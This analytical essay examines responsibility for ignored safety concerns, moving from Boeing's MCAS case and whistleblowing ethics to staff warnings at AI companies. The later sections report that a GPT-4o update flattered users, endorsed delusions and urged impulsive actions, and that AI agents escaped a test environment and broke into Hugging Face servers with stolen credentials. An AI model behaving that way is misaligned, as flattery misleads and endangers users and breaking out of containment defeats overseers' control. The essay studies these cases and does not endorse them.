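### What screening can catch

An example with invented numbers shows the choice a company faces before it knows the outcome. Suppose an aircraft programme receives 2,000 concerns in five years, and 20 are grave, meaning that they could lead to the loss of an aircraft. A full investigation costs $50,000 and always reveals whether a concern is grave. Under a narrow rule, the company investigates only the concerns that reviewers cannot explain away in a meeting, which covers half of the grave concerns and 5 percent of the rest. Under a broad rule, it also investigates any concern about software that can move the flight controls by itself,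 which raises those shares to 90 percent and 20 percent.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Investigate everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave concerns caught | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Other concerns investigated | 99 | 396 | 1,980 |
| Total cost | $5.45 million | $20.7 million | $100 million |
| Grave concerns missed | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Moving from the narrow rule to the broad one costs about $1.9 million for each additional grave concern caught, which is little compared with the loss of an airliner full of people. Catching the last two costs almost $40 million each. Under the broad rule, about 96 of every 100 investigations find nothing grave, so investigators may come to expect nothing and look less carefully, a risk the table does not include.

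Suppose that one in ten missed concerns ends in a crash. A company with the narrow rule can then expect one crash, and a company with the broad rule can expect 0.2. After any of these crashes, investigators will find an email in which an engineer raised the problem. If the two kinds of company are equally common, five in six of these crashes will happen at companies with the narrow rule, and one in six at companies with the broad rule, which screened their concerns well. An ignored warning is therefore evidence of bad screening, but not proof of it. Boeing's real figures could be very different.

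### Which criticisms survive

The fairest way to deal with hindsight is to ask whether a criticism would hold if neither aircraft had crashed. Some complaints about Boeing are much weaker by that test. The missing reply to the December 2015 email may mean little, because engineers often answer in person and many emails go unanswered. Managers on any large programme turn down useful equipment, so the refusal of the synthetic airspeed indicator by Boeing's managers would be unremarkable if the MAX had flown safely.

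The criticism of how Boeing answered the question about faulty data is much stronger. In June 2016 a colleague wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately. That was already wrong for the kind of fault that mattered most, a plausible but false reading from the one sensor in use. Participants in a review meeting a week later accepted that such a reading could activate MCAS. They decided against a redesign because they judged MCAS minor compared with the other systems that would react, and they planned no additional flight tests. Even without foreseeing a crash, Boeing should have tested that judgement, because it concerned how the flight controls would behave when a sensor failed.

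Boeing's testing is open to the same kind of criticism. In December 2018 Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that it had not repeated several tests after the 2016 redesign. The redesign made MCAS four times as powerful, which was a reason to repeat them regardless of how the aircraft later performed. Boeing had also based a hazard rating on pilots' training and then left MCAS out of that training, a contradiction that anybody could have seen without a crash.

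### The engineer who asks and accepts the answer

The engineer who asked about faulty data in June 2016 received a confident reply, and the review meeting then decided that no redesign was needed. The House Committee's staff quote no objection from the engineer to the reply or the decision. Engineers could not build an airliner without trusting colleagues about systems they do not know. But the obvious next question was how software that read one sensor could tell that the sensor was wrong. If the engineer never asked it, that was a small fault. The colleague who gave the wrong answer was more at fault, because people were entitled to rely on it.

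Some people would say that the engineer should have gone outside the company. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed what The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* describes as the standard framework for deciding this. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* also summarises it. There are five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
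2. The employee has told their immediate supervisor about the threat.
3. If the supervisor does nothing, the employee has taken the matter further inside the company, up to the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable outsider.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change.

In De George's view, the first three conditions make whistleblowing permissible, and all five together make it a duty.

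Davis argues in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* that this theory does not fit what real whistleblowers do. It rests on the idea that people must prevent serious harm when they can do so without much harm to themselves, but whistleblowers often suffer badly for speaking up, as engineering students at TU Delft are warned in one course. They also seldom prevent the harm, and some reveal wrongs that hurt nobody or speak only after the damage is done. Davis tests the theory on Roger Boisjoly, whose testimony about Challenger came too late to save the crew.

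Davis bases the duty to speak out on complicity rather than on preventing harm, because he holds that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong. In his view, employees should speak out if they justifiably and correctly believe that their organization is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they reveal what they know. Defenders of De George reply that Davis has misread both the theory and the model cases.

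Neither De George's account nor Davis's gives the engineer of June 2016 a duty to go public. De George requires a documented threat that the employee has already reported up the hierarchy, and Davis requires a belief that the company is doing wrong. Someone who has asked a question and received a reassuring answer meets neither requirement.

De George's and Davis's accounts differ more after the first crash. If a Boeing accountant had come across the test pilot's 10-second reaction in November 2018, while the MAX was still flying, and had failed to interest the board, De George's conditions would probably oblige the accountant to speak out, because the evidence was in writing and could have affected the decision to keep flying. Davis's account might not, since an accountant's work contributes little to the design of flight controls. Davis's account would oblige an engineer who had helped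 to write the requirements for MCAS to speak out, even if the engineer was convinced that nobody would listen. De George's would not, because his fifth condition requires good reason to believe that speaking out will bring change.

Both theories are about people who have already reached a conclusion. A more modest duty, to keep asking until someone had tested the answer, would have helped most in June 2016.

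### What the double role adds

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes between reports made within an organization, to a supervisory authority and to the public, and says the last kind raises the most ethical questions. For most employees, going to the regulator is a serious step. But an authorized representative (AR) works on behalf of the FAA, so telling the FAA about a doubt is closer to doing the job than to blowing the whistle. An AR therefore needs less evidence than other employees to justify such a report, and can hardly be accused of disloyalty for making it.

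But the FAA had made this difficult. Engineers who checked designs for the FAA used to deal regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the present system, Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 ARs, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists received. The JATR, the international panel that reviewed the certification, found that ARs could contact the FAA's Boeing office only for technical clarification of an agreed way of showing compliance. It concluded that this prevented ARs from communicating concerns freely.

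More than 520 people answered Boeing's 2016 survey of its ARs. Of those who reported undue pressure, 80 percent had experienced it more than once. Some respondents also said that their double role caused confusion. An AR who is also the company's expert on a subject may be unsure whether a doubt comes from their work as an AR or as the company's expert.

The December 2015 engineer thus had a stronger reason than other employees to tell the FAA, but had only a question to report. The ARs who handled the coordination sheets are easier to criticise, because they had a written test result containing the word "catastrophic", which has a formal meaning in certification. Each may have assumed that somebody else would pass it on or that no rule required it. They owe the FAA an explanation, however much blame they deserve. The missing rule is a good defence against a charge of breaking the rules but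 a weaker one against blame, since the role existed to give the FAA someone at Boeing who would look at a result like this on its behalf.

### The manager who approves without knowing

Teal, the chief project engineer, told the House Committee that he approved the redesign of MCAS without knowing three basic facts about it. Ignorance usually excuses a person, unless they are to blame for it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John presses a button that he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks an arm. John seems to have an excuse unless he threw away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign by the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such an earlier act a "benighting act", one that leaves a person ignorant of the wrong they later do.

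But if John did not realise that he ought to read the booklet, he seems to have an excuse for throwing it away too, unless he was also to blame for that ignorance. On this reasoning, he is to blame only if his ignorance traces back to something he did knowing it was wrong. Volitionists accept this, even though it means that people deserve blame much less often than we suppose.

Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes the main disagreement about when people are culpable for their ignorance. Volitionists say they are culpable only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, while attributionists say they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists have too narrow an idea of control and offers an alternative. On Rudy's kind of account, people are culpable,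 roughly, if they could and should have become aware of what they missed.

Volitionists would blame Teal only if he realised in March 2016 that he ought to ask more about MCAS, and there is no evidence that he realised this. Attributionists would ask whether he cared too little about safety. He had followed the risk to pilot training closely, and Boeing gave him shares after the MAX's first flight, partly for helping to keep the programme on schedule. But schedules and training were part of his job, so attending to them does not prove that he was indifferent to passengers.

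Rudy's approach is the least favourable to the chief engineer, because he could easily have found out that MCAS relied on one sensor. In his defence, the engineers' presentation that day was about how the aircraft behaved near a stall, so it drew attention to handling rather than failures. A chief engineer also cannot ask about every function on an airliner, but he had more reason to ask about MCAS because he was approving a change that made it more powerful.

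The capacity view seems the right standard for managers. Under volitionism, a manager who never wonders what might be missing has the best excuse, much as companies that leave their reports unread benefit in the puzzle about deaf companies. On the capacity view, Teal deserves some blame for not asking a question he could easily have asked, but far less than someone who knew the answer and signed.

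Teal and Leverkuhn, the programme's general manager, told the Committee that they did know about the survey of ARs, but neither regarded undue pressure as a significant problem. John Hamilton, then Boeing's chief engineer, testified that the company trained managers in how to treat ARs and carried out audits, and that the FAA had agreed with its actions. If so, Boeing did respond to the survey, but it is less clear that its response made it easier for an AR to take a doubt to the FAA.

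### Pilots and the moral crumple zone

Pilots are easy to blame for a crash because they were the last people who could have prevented it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology instead of a person.

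One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle of attack became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, as if lowering the nose had been a mistake. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors.

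Operators are not always blamed for accidents. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything had gone wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that a moral crumple zone is most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

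This fits the first months after the Lion Air crash. Boeing's bulletin of 6 November 2018 directed crews to existing procedures without naming MCAS, and the FAA removed a reference to MCAS from its own draft directive. Readers of either document could easily have concluded that the crew had failed to follow a familiar checklist. Blame later moved to Boeing as investigators published their findings about the design.

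Elish distinguishes the moral crumple zone from ordinary scapegoating, which Forkner alleged at his trial, because the structure of the system helps direct the blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. Boeing created the same effect when it assumed, in its safety analysis of MCAS, that pilots would stop a false activation within seconds. Under that assumption, any crew that took longer had failed to do its part.

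Three crews faced a false activation, including the one that landed safely the night before the Lion Air crash. The NTSB found that they all responded differently and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. If only one crew had failed to respond that way, the fault might lie with that crew, but since all three did, the problem more likely lay in Boeing's assumption. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that a sudden crisis interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse it and act.

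The crews' actions still matter. The NTSB thought the Ethiopian pilots could have recovered the aircraft. But a pilot's mistake can partly explain a crash without the pilot deserving much blame, if the mistake came amid several false alarms and a minute or two of fighting the controls. The Uber operator who was watching television had much less excuse.

### What delegation leaves to the FAA

The FAA did not know many things about MCAS because it had delegated the job of finding them out. Porter (2021) argues in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* that people who delegate a task to a machine remain responsible for the harm it does, even if they could no longer control or foresee it. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if their purpose in delegating did not justify the risk to others. The argument extends naturally to a regulator that delegates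 to people, except that Boeing's authorized representatives (ARs) can share the blame and present-day machines cannot.

The FAA had reasonable grounds to delegate, because it has limited staff and manufacturers know their own designs best. But it still chose what to delegate and had to supervise that work. According to the JATR, the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 ARs. Each engineer had more than 60 ARs to oversee on average, in addition to their own certification work. The panel doubted that this staffing was enough. It also observed that the FAA did not appear to commonly let manufacturers accept their own certification plans.

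The FAA also failed to use what its own staff knew. Its test pilots in Seattle had learned of the redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the group that set pilot training, which had agreed to remove MCAS from the manual. Blaming the test pilots would be harsh, since they may have assumed that Boeing had told everyone. The House Committee's staff point out that nobody at the FAA oversaw the whole certification, and the agency's leaders are responsible for that.

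Those leaders had heard objections to delegation. In a report dated February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency planned to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent. They argued that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own compliance correctly, and that later audits were unlikely to find an unsafe design. The unions had jobs to protect, and their report may have seemed less convincing then than it does in hindsight. It also came too late to change how the FAA had handled MCAS. But the unions sent it to the director of the FAA's Aircraft Certification Service, so the director had been warned of the danger.

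## Staff warnings inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies also raise safety concerns, but outsiders can seldom find out what happens next. Few outsiders have seen internal records like those the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected from Boeing. Most of the evidence comes from company statements, former employees and journalists, so it is often clear that someone raised a concern but not how others at the company judged it.

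Of the five steps from a concern to a changed product, the last is much easier for AI models than for aircraft, because a company can replace a chatbot for all its users in about a day. But recognising a problem is harder, because developers train a model rather than write its behaviour line by line. They then test what it does, and a tester may sense that something is wrong without being able to name it.

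### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some testers at OpenAI had this experience in April 2025, when the company was about to update GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could be a risk to people's mental health.

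OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback from users, but it did not mention the testers. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, mentioned them three days later.

According to the second account, OpenAI first trains a model on examples of good answers, then has it answer prompts, scores the answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

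Four kinds of checks came before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on prepared test sets | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the release |
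| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |

The testers did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. But OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. None of this work had yet produced a test that OpenAI ran before a release.

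OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but released it because users in the trial had responded well. It later described the decision as "the wrong call". The developer Simon Willison commented that OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the human testers (Willison, 2025).

The A/B test was weak evidence that the testers were wrong, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had helped to cause the problem. If users give a thumbs-up to 60 percent of honest answers and 70 percent of flattering ones, training on these ratings makes the model flatter people more, which raises its score in a trial that counts the same ratings. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS was similarly circular. OpenAI's expert testers were the check most likely to catch the fault, because their judgments didn't depend on what users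 enjoyed.

The testers' description, "slightly off", gave OpenAI little to go on. By then the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, and testers may have had doubts about others that turned out well. A rule that any unease stops a release would stop many good ones. But OpenAI could have delayed the release for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them, much as someone at Boeing could have looked up the answer to the question about a single sensor.

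The concern got through the first four steps, since testers noticed something and reported it, and others weighed it and made a decision. But it did not change the update that users received. To tell whether this was divergence or a reasoned rejection, we would need to know whether a stronger objection could have stopped the release. OpenAI says it considered stopping, which suggests that one could have, but its rules did not make this easy. The evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its measures of misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress. Even a tester who had written that the model was endorsing people's delusions would have had no formal test result to cite.

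OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, whereas airlines kept flying the MAX for more than four months after its first crash. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a few days was long enough to affect many conversations. Being able to undo a release quickly may also make a company less careful beforehand, because mistakes seem easy to correct.

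OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let some users try updates early and describe each update's known limitations. If OpenAI kept these promises, the testers' concern did change a safeguard, but only after the harm that heeding it might have prevented. Whether the safeguard works will depend on how OpenAI treats the next vague objection to a model that users like.

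All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, but "slightly off" is the company's summary, and the testers' notes might have been more or less alarming.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Staff at OpenAI also had to assess a concern about a user. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The German broadcaster DW reported that the victims were Van Rootselaar's mother and stepbrother, five children and a teacher.

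OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for breaking its usage policy (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The company has confirmed that it considered alerting the Canadian authorities at the time. A police spokesman confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

The technology publication The Decoder summarises the Wall Street Journal's report on the internal discussion as follows. Over several days in June 2025, Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. When users express an intent to harm others, OpenAI passes the conversations to human reviewers, who can involve the police. About a dozen employees discussed the posts. Some saw them as a possible sign of real violence and urged senior management to contact the police.

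Summaries of the report differ on who made the decision. According to The Decoder, staff appealed to management and OpenAI decided not to act. According to Fortune (2026), the dozen employees debated whether to act and decided against it. If managers overruled the employees, the case resembles the night before the Challenger launch. If the group itself decided, a minority lost an ordinary argument among colleagues.

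OpenAI replied that it had not identified any credible or imminent planning, and that the account had not met its threshold for going to the police, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

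As OpenAI describes it, this looks more like reasoned rejection than divergence. Staff recognised the danger, reported it and checked it against a rule, and a message that named a school and a date would presumably have met that rule. The company also closed the account. But a ban mainly protects the service. A dangerous person remains just as dangerous afterwards, and the company can no longer see what that person writes on the account.

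The rule itself is easier to criticise, because it required the risk to be imminent. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even someone who had known in June 2025 exactly what would happen could have said that it was not imminent. If the rule had required only a credible risk, OpenAI might have called the police.

A lower threshold can also do harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10,000 users a year write about guns in a way that alarms a reviewer, and two of them later attack someone. Reporting all of them would send the police to 9,998 people who would never have hurt anyone, including novelists and angry teenagers, and users would learn that the police may see their private conversations. Reviewers could report fewer harmless people if they can identify the serious cases, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar accounts its staff looked at that year. Altman wrote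 his apology knowing what had followed, so it does not settle whether the company's decision was unreasonable at the time.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A different kind of dispute is about what happens to employees who pass on concerns. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, examined OpenAI's internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

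About a month later OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation. The three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership and published it on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) report the reasons that, by their own accounts, OpenAI gave them:

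| Employee | Role | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | How Korbak had communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Worked on the investigation and on keeping AI systems possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
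| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when asked |

Korbak added that OpenAI gave the reason only orally and did not say which messages it objected to. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and said that OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In their letter, the three also denied leaking concerns about a new model, Astra, to *The Information*. They urged OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its commitment to bring in outside auditors. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to justify restricting METR's access.

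OpenAI rejects this account. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three former employees' recommendations. OpenAI also said it was still committed to outside evaluators.

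By 9 October neither side had published evidence that settled the dispute, and OpenAI had not said which documents or messages were involved. An employer can have good reasons for keeping such details private, and a company with valuable models needs to control sensitive information. The two accounts overlap in places. Wang does not deny having had access to the executive's inbox, so that dispute is about permission and intent. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was part of the complaint but not all of it.

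It would help most to know how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material. The former employees' explanation would become much more likely if others had shared such material with people outside the safety field and kept their jobs, while OpenAI's would become much more likely if it had dismissed people in other departments for the same thing.

The dismissals could discourage reporting even if OpenAI is right about the facts, because its remaining employees cannot see the evidence. If they cannot tell normal cooperation with METR from misconduct, the safest course for them is to tell METR less. Boeing's survey of authorized representatives found the same kind of fear. OpenAI could reduce this fear without publishing anything about the three dismissed employees by telling staff in writing what they may share with an outside evaluator and who can approve sharing anything else.

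### Resignations, open letters and protests

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a wave of departures from OpenAI in May 2024 that began with co-founder Ilya Sutskever and continued with Jan Leike, who led a team working on the safety of future, more powerful systems. On 4 June 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

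The signatories asked for a way to raise concerns and did not report a particular fault. More recent warnings have been about the direction of the whole industry. After the Hugging Face hack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for "pacing", a word Wang coined for slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety can catch up. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports his charge that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety and were "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

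Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared part of this concern. Later that week he said that gaining even a year or two by slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make models safer (PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up*, 2026). In most of the other cases, a concern had to reach someone with the authority to act on it, but here the head of the company already accepted much of it. If Coxon is right about the rivalry, the obstacle is that any company that slows down alone may fall behind, which a better internal reporting system would not change.

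The warnings may still have had some effect. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. NPR describes this as a response to the safety concerns, but the hack, the open letter and Coxon's resignation all came within about two months, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed. Both companies had also paused some evaluations over the summer while they added monitoring and other safeguards, but only after their models had broken into real computer systems. Like Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the pauses were a response to an accident, so they don't show that the companies would have responded to a prediction of one.

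Public warnings can also reach legislators. In November 2026, prominent Democrats called for new restrictions on AI after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the leading companies (Mills, 2026, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*).

Employees had a clearer success at Google. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) credits employee protests with halting the company's contracts for Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The protesters had some advantages over the OpenAI testers. There were many of them, they acted in public, and they had one specific demand, which Google could meet on its own. Their objection was also moral rather than technical, so nobody had to test whether they were right.

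But dropping a contract does not itself make a product safer, and the customer can hire another company to do the same work. Pi and colleagues analysed 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or the organizations behind them, and found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They also list ways organizations resist, such as denying responsibility, playing down the harm or making a small concession to gain time. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their work cannot show what share of protests succeed, and it probably misses concerns that an engineer raised privately and a manager fixed without publicity.

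### What studies of practitioners find

Researchers can learn about some of the less publicized cases by interviewing people at technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. All of them drew on people who work in industry, through interviews, surveys, workshops or other methods. "Responsible AI" is the industry's broad term for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar goals.

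More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than building and releasing AI systems. Practitioners describe badly understaffed teams that have to fit their checks into a schedule set by product teams and, with too little time, may test a system for bias only superficially. Leaders often resist proposals for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners move to jobs with more resources, and others worry that their reviews have become a formality. The problem seems to be worse at start-ups, which are struggling to survive and rarely have a dedicated team.

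These complaints mostly concern the fourth step, the decision by someone with authority, but the review also finds weaknesses in earlier steps. Many practitioners lack the training to recognise a problem or judge it well. For example, Kaur and colleagues observed in 2020 that data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand, and so explained away suspicious model behaviour. Reporting is difficult for data annotators, who label the material used to train models. They often work for an outside contractor under tight deadlines, and have few ways to tell the AI company that its labelling instructions are biased.

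In the early studies, tests for unfair treatment of different groups usually depended on one motivated employee or followed a public scandal. Developers sometimes discovered a bias by chance or discussed it only in casual conversation. Since 2023, however, many practitioners have described established procedures, specialised jobs and formal policies. Some companies have set up review boards, but these are still rare and often lack the authority or money to influence a product. A board without authority improves the third step but not the fourth.

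Practitioners also reported that arguments about reputation, long-term profit, customer demand and regulation persuade their leaders more than appeals to ethics alone. Some companies, for instance, gave higher priority to explaining their models' decisions once customers asked for it. Boeing likewise changed MCAS quickly for handling and certification reasons. Practitioners may therefore be more persuasive if they connect a safety concern to a reason the company already acts on. The company may then do only as much as the business case requires, however, and several studies in the review warn that safety work can turn into branding.

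The figure of 120 counts papers that mention a problem, not people or companies that have it. The 106 interview studies had 27 participants on average. If only one practitioner in 20 complained about a lack of support, about 75 percent of studies of that size would include at least one complaint, roughly the same share as 120 out of 161. The real share of dissatisfied practitioners is probably much higher than one in 20, since researchers usually report themes that several people raise, but the count alone doesn't show how much higher.

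Interviews have other limits. Someone whose project lost its funding can describe what that was like, but may not know why managers made the decision, and the managers might remember it differently. People who work on responsible AI also have an interest in saying their teams need more staff, though they may well be right. Few studies checked such accounts by other means. Three observed practitioners at work, and two ran controlled experiments. The participants were mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had written papers of the kind they were reviewing.

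Researchers have the least evidence about the companies where the stakes may be highest. Most of the studies were about older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict whether a borrower will repay a loan, rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to the developers of the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and they call for longer-term studies of those companies.

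AI developers, unlike other safety-critical industries, have no reliable system for learning from one another's failures. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a useful exception, but it describes only one concern, which turned out to be justified. To judge how well the company listens to its testers, readers would also need to know what those testers said about earlier updates, including the concerns that proved unfounded.

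## Where responsibility lies in a company that develops AI

Outsiders rarely have enough evidence about an AI company to judge directly whether anyone there deserves blame. One alternative is to reason from a case with a fuller record, such as Boeing's:

1. Boeing's staff raised a danger in MCAS, Boeing was able to remove the danger, and it delivered the aircraft without doing so.
2. Boeing, or some of the people who ran the 737 MAX programme, are blameworthy for this.
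3. An AI developer that releases a model after its staff have raised a danger in it resembles Boeing in every way that matters for blame.
4. That developer, or some of the people who run it, are therefore blameworthy too.

Boeing's staff can be said to have raised a danger only if that includes asking questions and recording a worrying test result, because the surviving records contain no firm warning about MCAS. The comparison with Boeing therefore gives little support to blaming an AI company for overruling a firm warning, and more to blaming it for not finding out whether a vague warning was right.

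The claim about blame assumes that people can be culpable for not knowing what they should have found out. Anyone who rejects that assumption would have to excuse both Teal, who was the chief project engineer, and an uninformed manager at an AI company. The claim doesn't depend on whether companies are moral agents, because it also covers individuals.

Most of the dispute is about whether AI developers resemble Boeing. Both work under schedule pressure, since Boeing was trying to catch up with Airbus and AI companies are racing one another. In both industries a company's own staff judge its products, but AI developers have fewer outside checks. Boeing's authorized representatives at least had a formal duty to the FAA, whereas most AI testers answer only to their employer. An executive order of June 2026 lets the US government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for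 up to a month before release, but, as Newsday reported, participation is voluntary.

At an AI company, as at Boeing, the people who know about a problem may not be the people with the authority to act on it, though the separation doesn't always take the same form. Teal said he had never heard about the test pilot who reacted slowly. The people at OpenAI who released the GPT-4o update had heard that testers were uneasy, so their decision was more like the decision to launch Challenger.

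### What is different about AI

AI developers have no shared scale like aviation's hazard classes, so a manager deciding whether one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations should stop a release has no standard limit to consult. This makes it harder to blame the manager for a borderline decision, because a reasonable person might have drawn the line elsewhere. A bad limit is easier to blame on the company because it chose the limit itself, whereas Boeing could tell its critics that an FAA review had found no broken rules.

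AI developers also cannot specify a model's behavior the way Boeing's engineers specified MCAS. An AI engineer quoted in *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) said that in traditional software it is clear when line 300 of a file caused a problem, but that AI systems are probabilistic, so it is hard to say who is accountable. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), people sometimes hold a manufacturer responsible when a machine departs from its specification. That test is of little use for a chatbot, because nobody has specified each of its answers.

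A developer can reasonably excuse a behaviour as unpredictable only until someone sees it. Once a tester can reproduce a dangerous answer, the company can foresee more of them, even if nobody knows which part of the training caused it. Because developers know that training can have unexpected results, they have reason to test more widely than makers of ordinary software do.

A developer can often withdraw an update within days, which limits the harm, so it can be reasonable to release a model despite small doubts. But waiting is also easier for an AI company than it was for Boeing, which would have had to redesign and retest MCAS. An AI company can usually keep the old model running for another week, so it has less excuse for skipping that precaution. Some harm is also permanent, because restoring the old model doesn't help a user who has already followed dangerous advice, and a company cannot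 recall a model that other people have downloaded.

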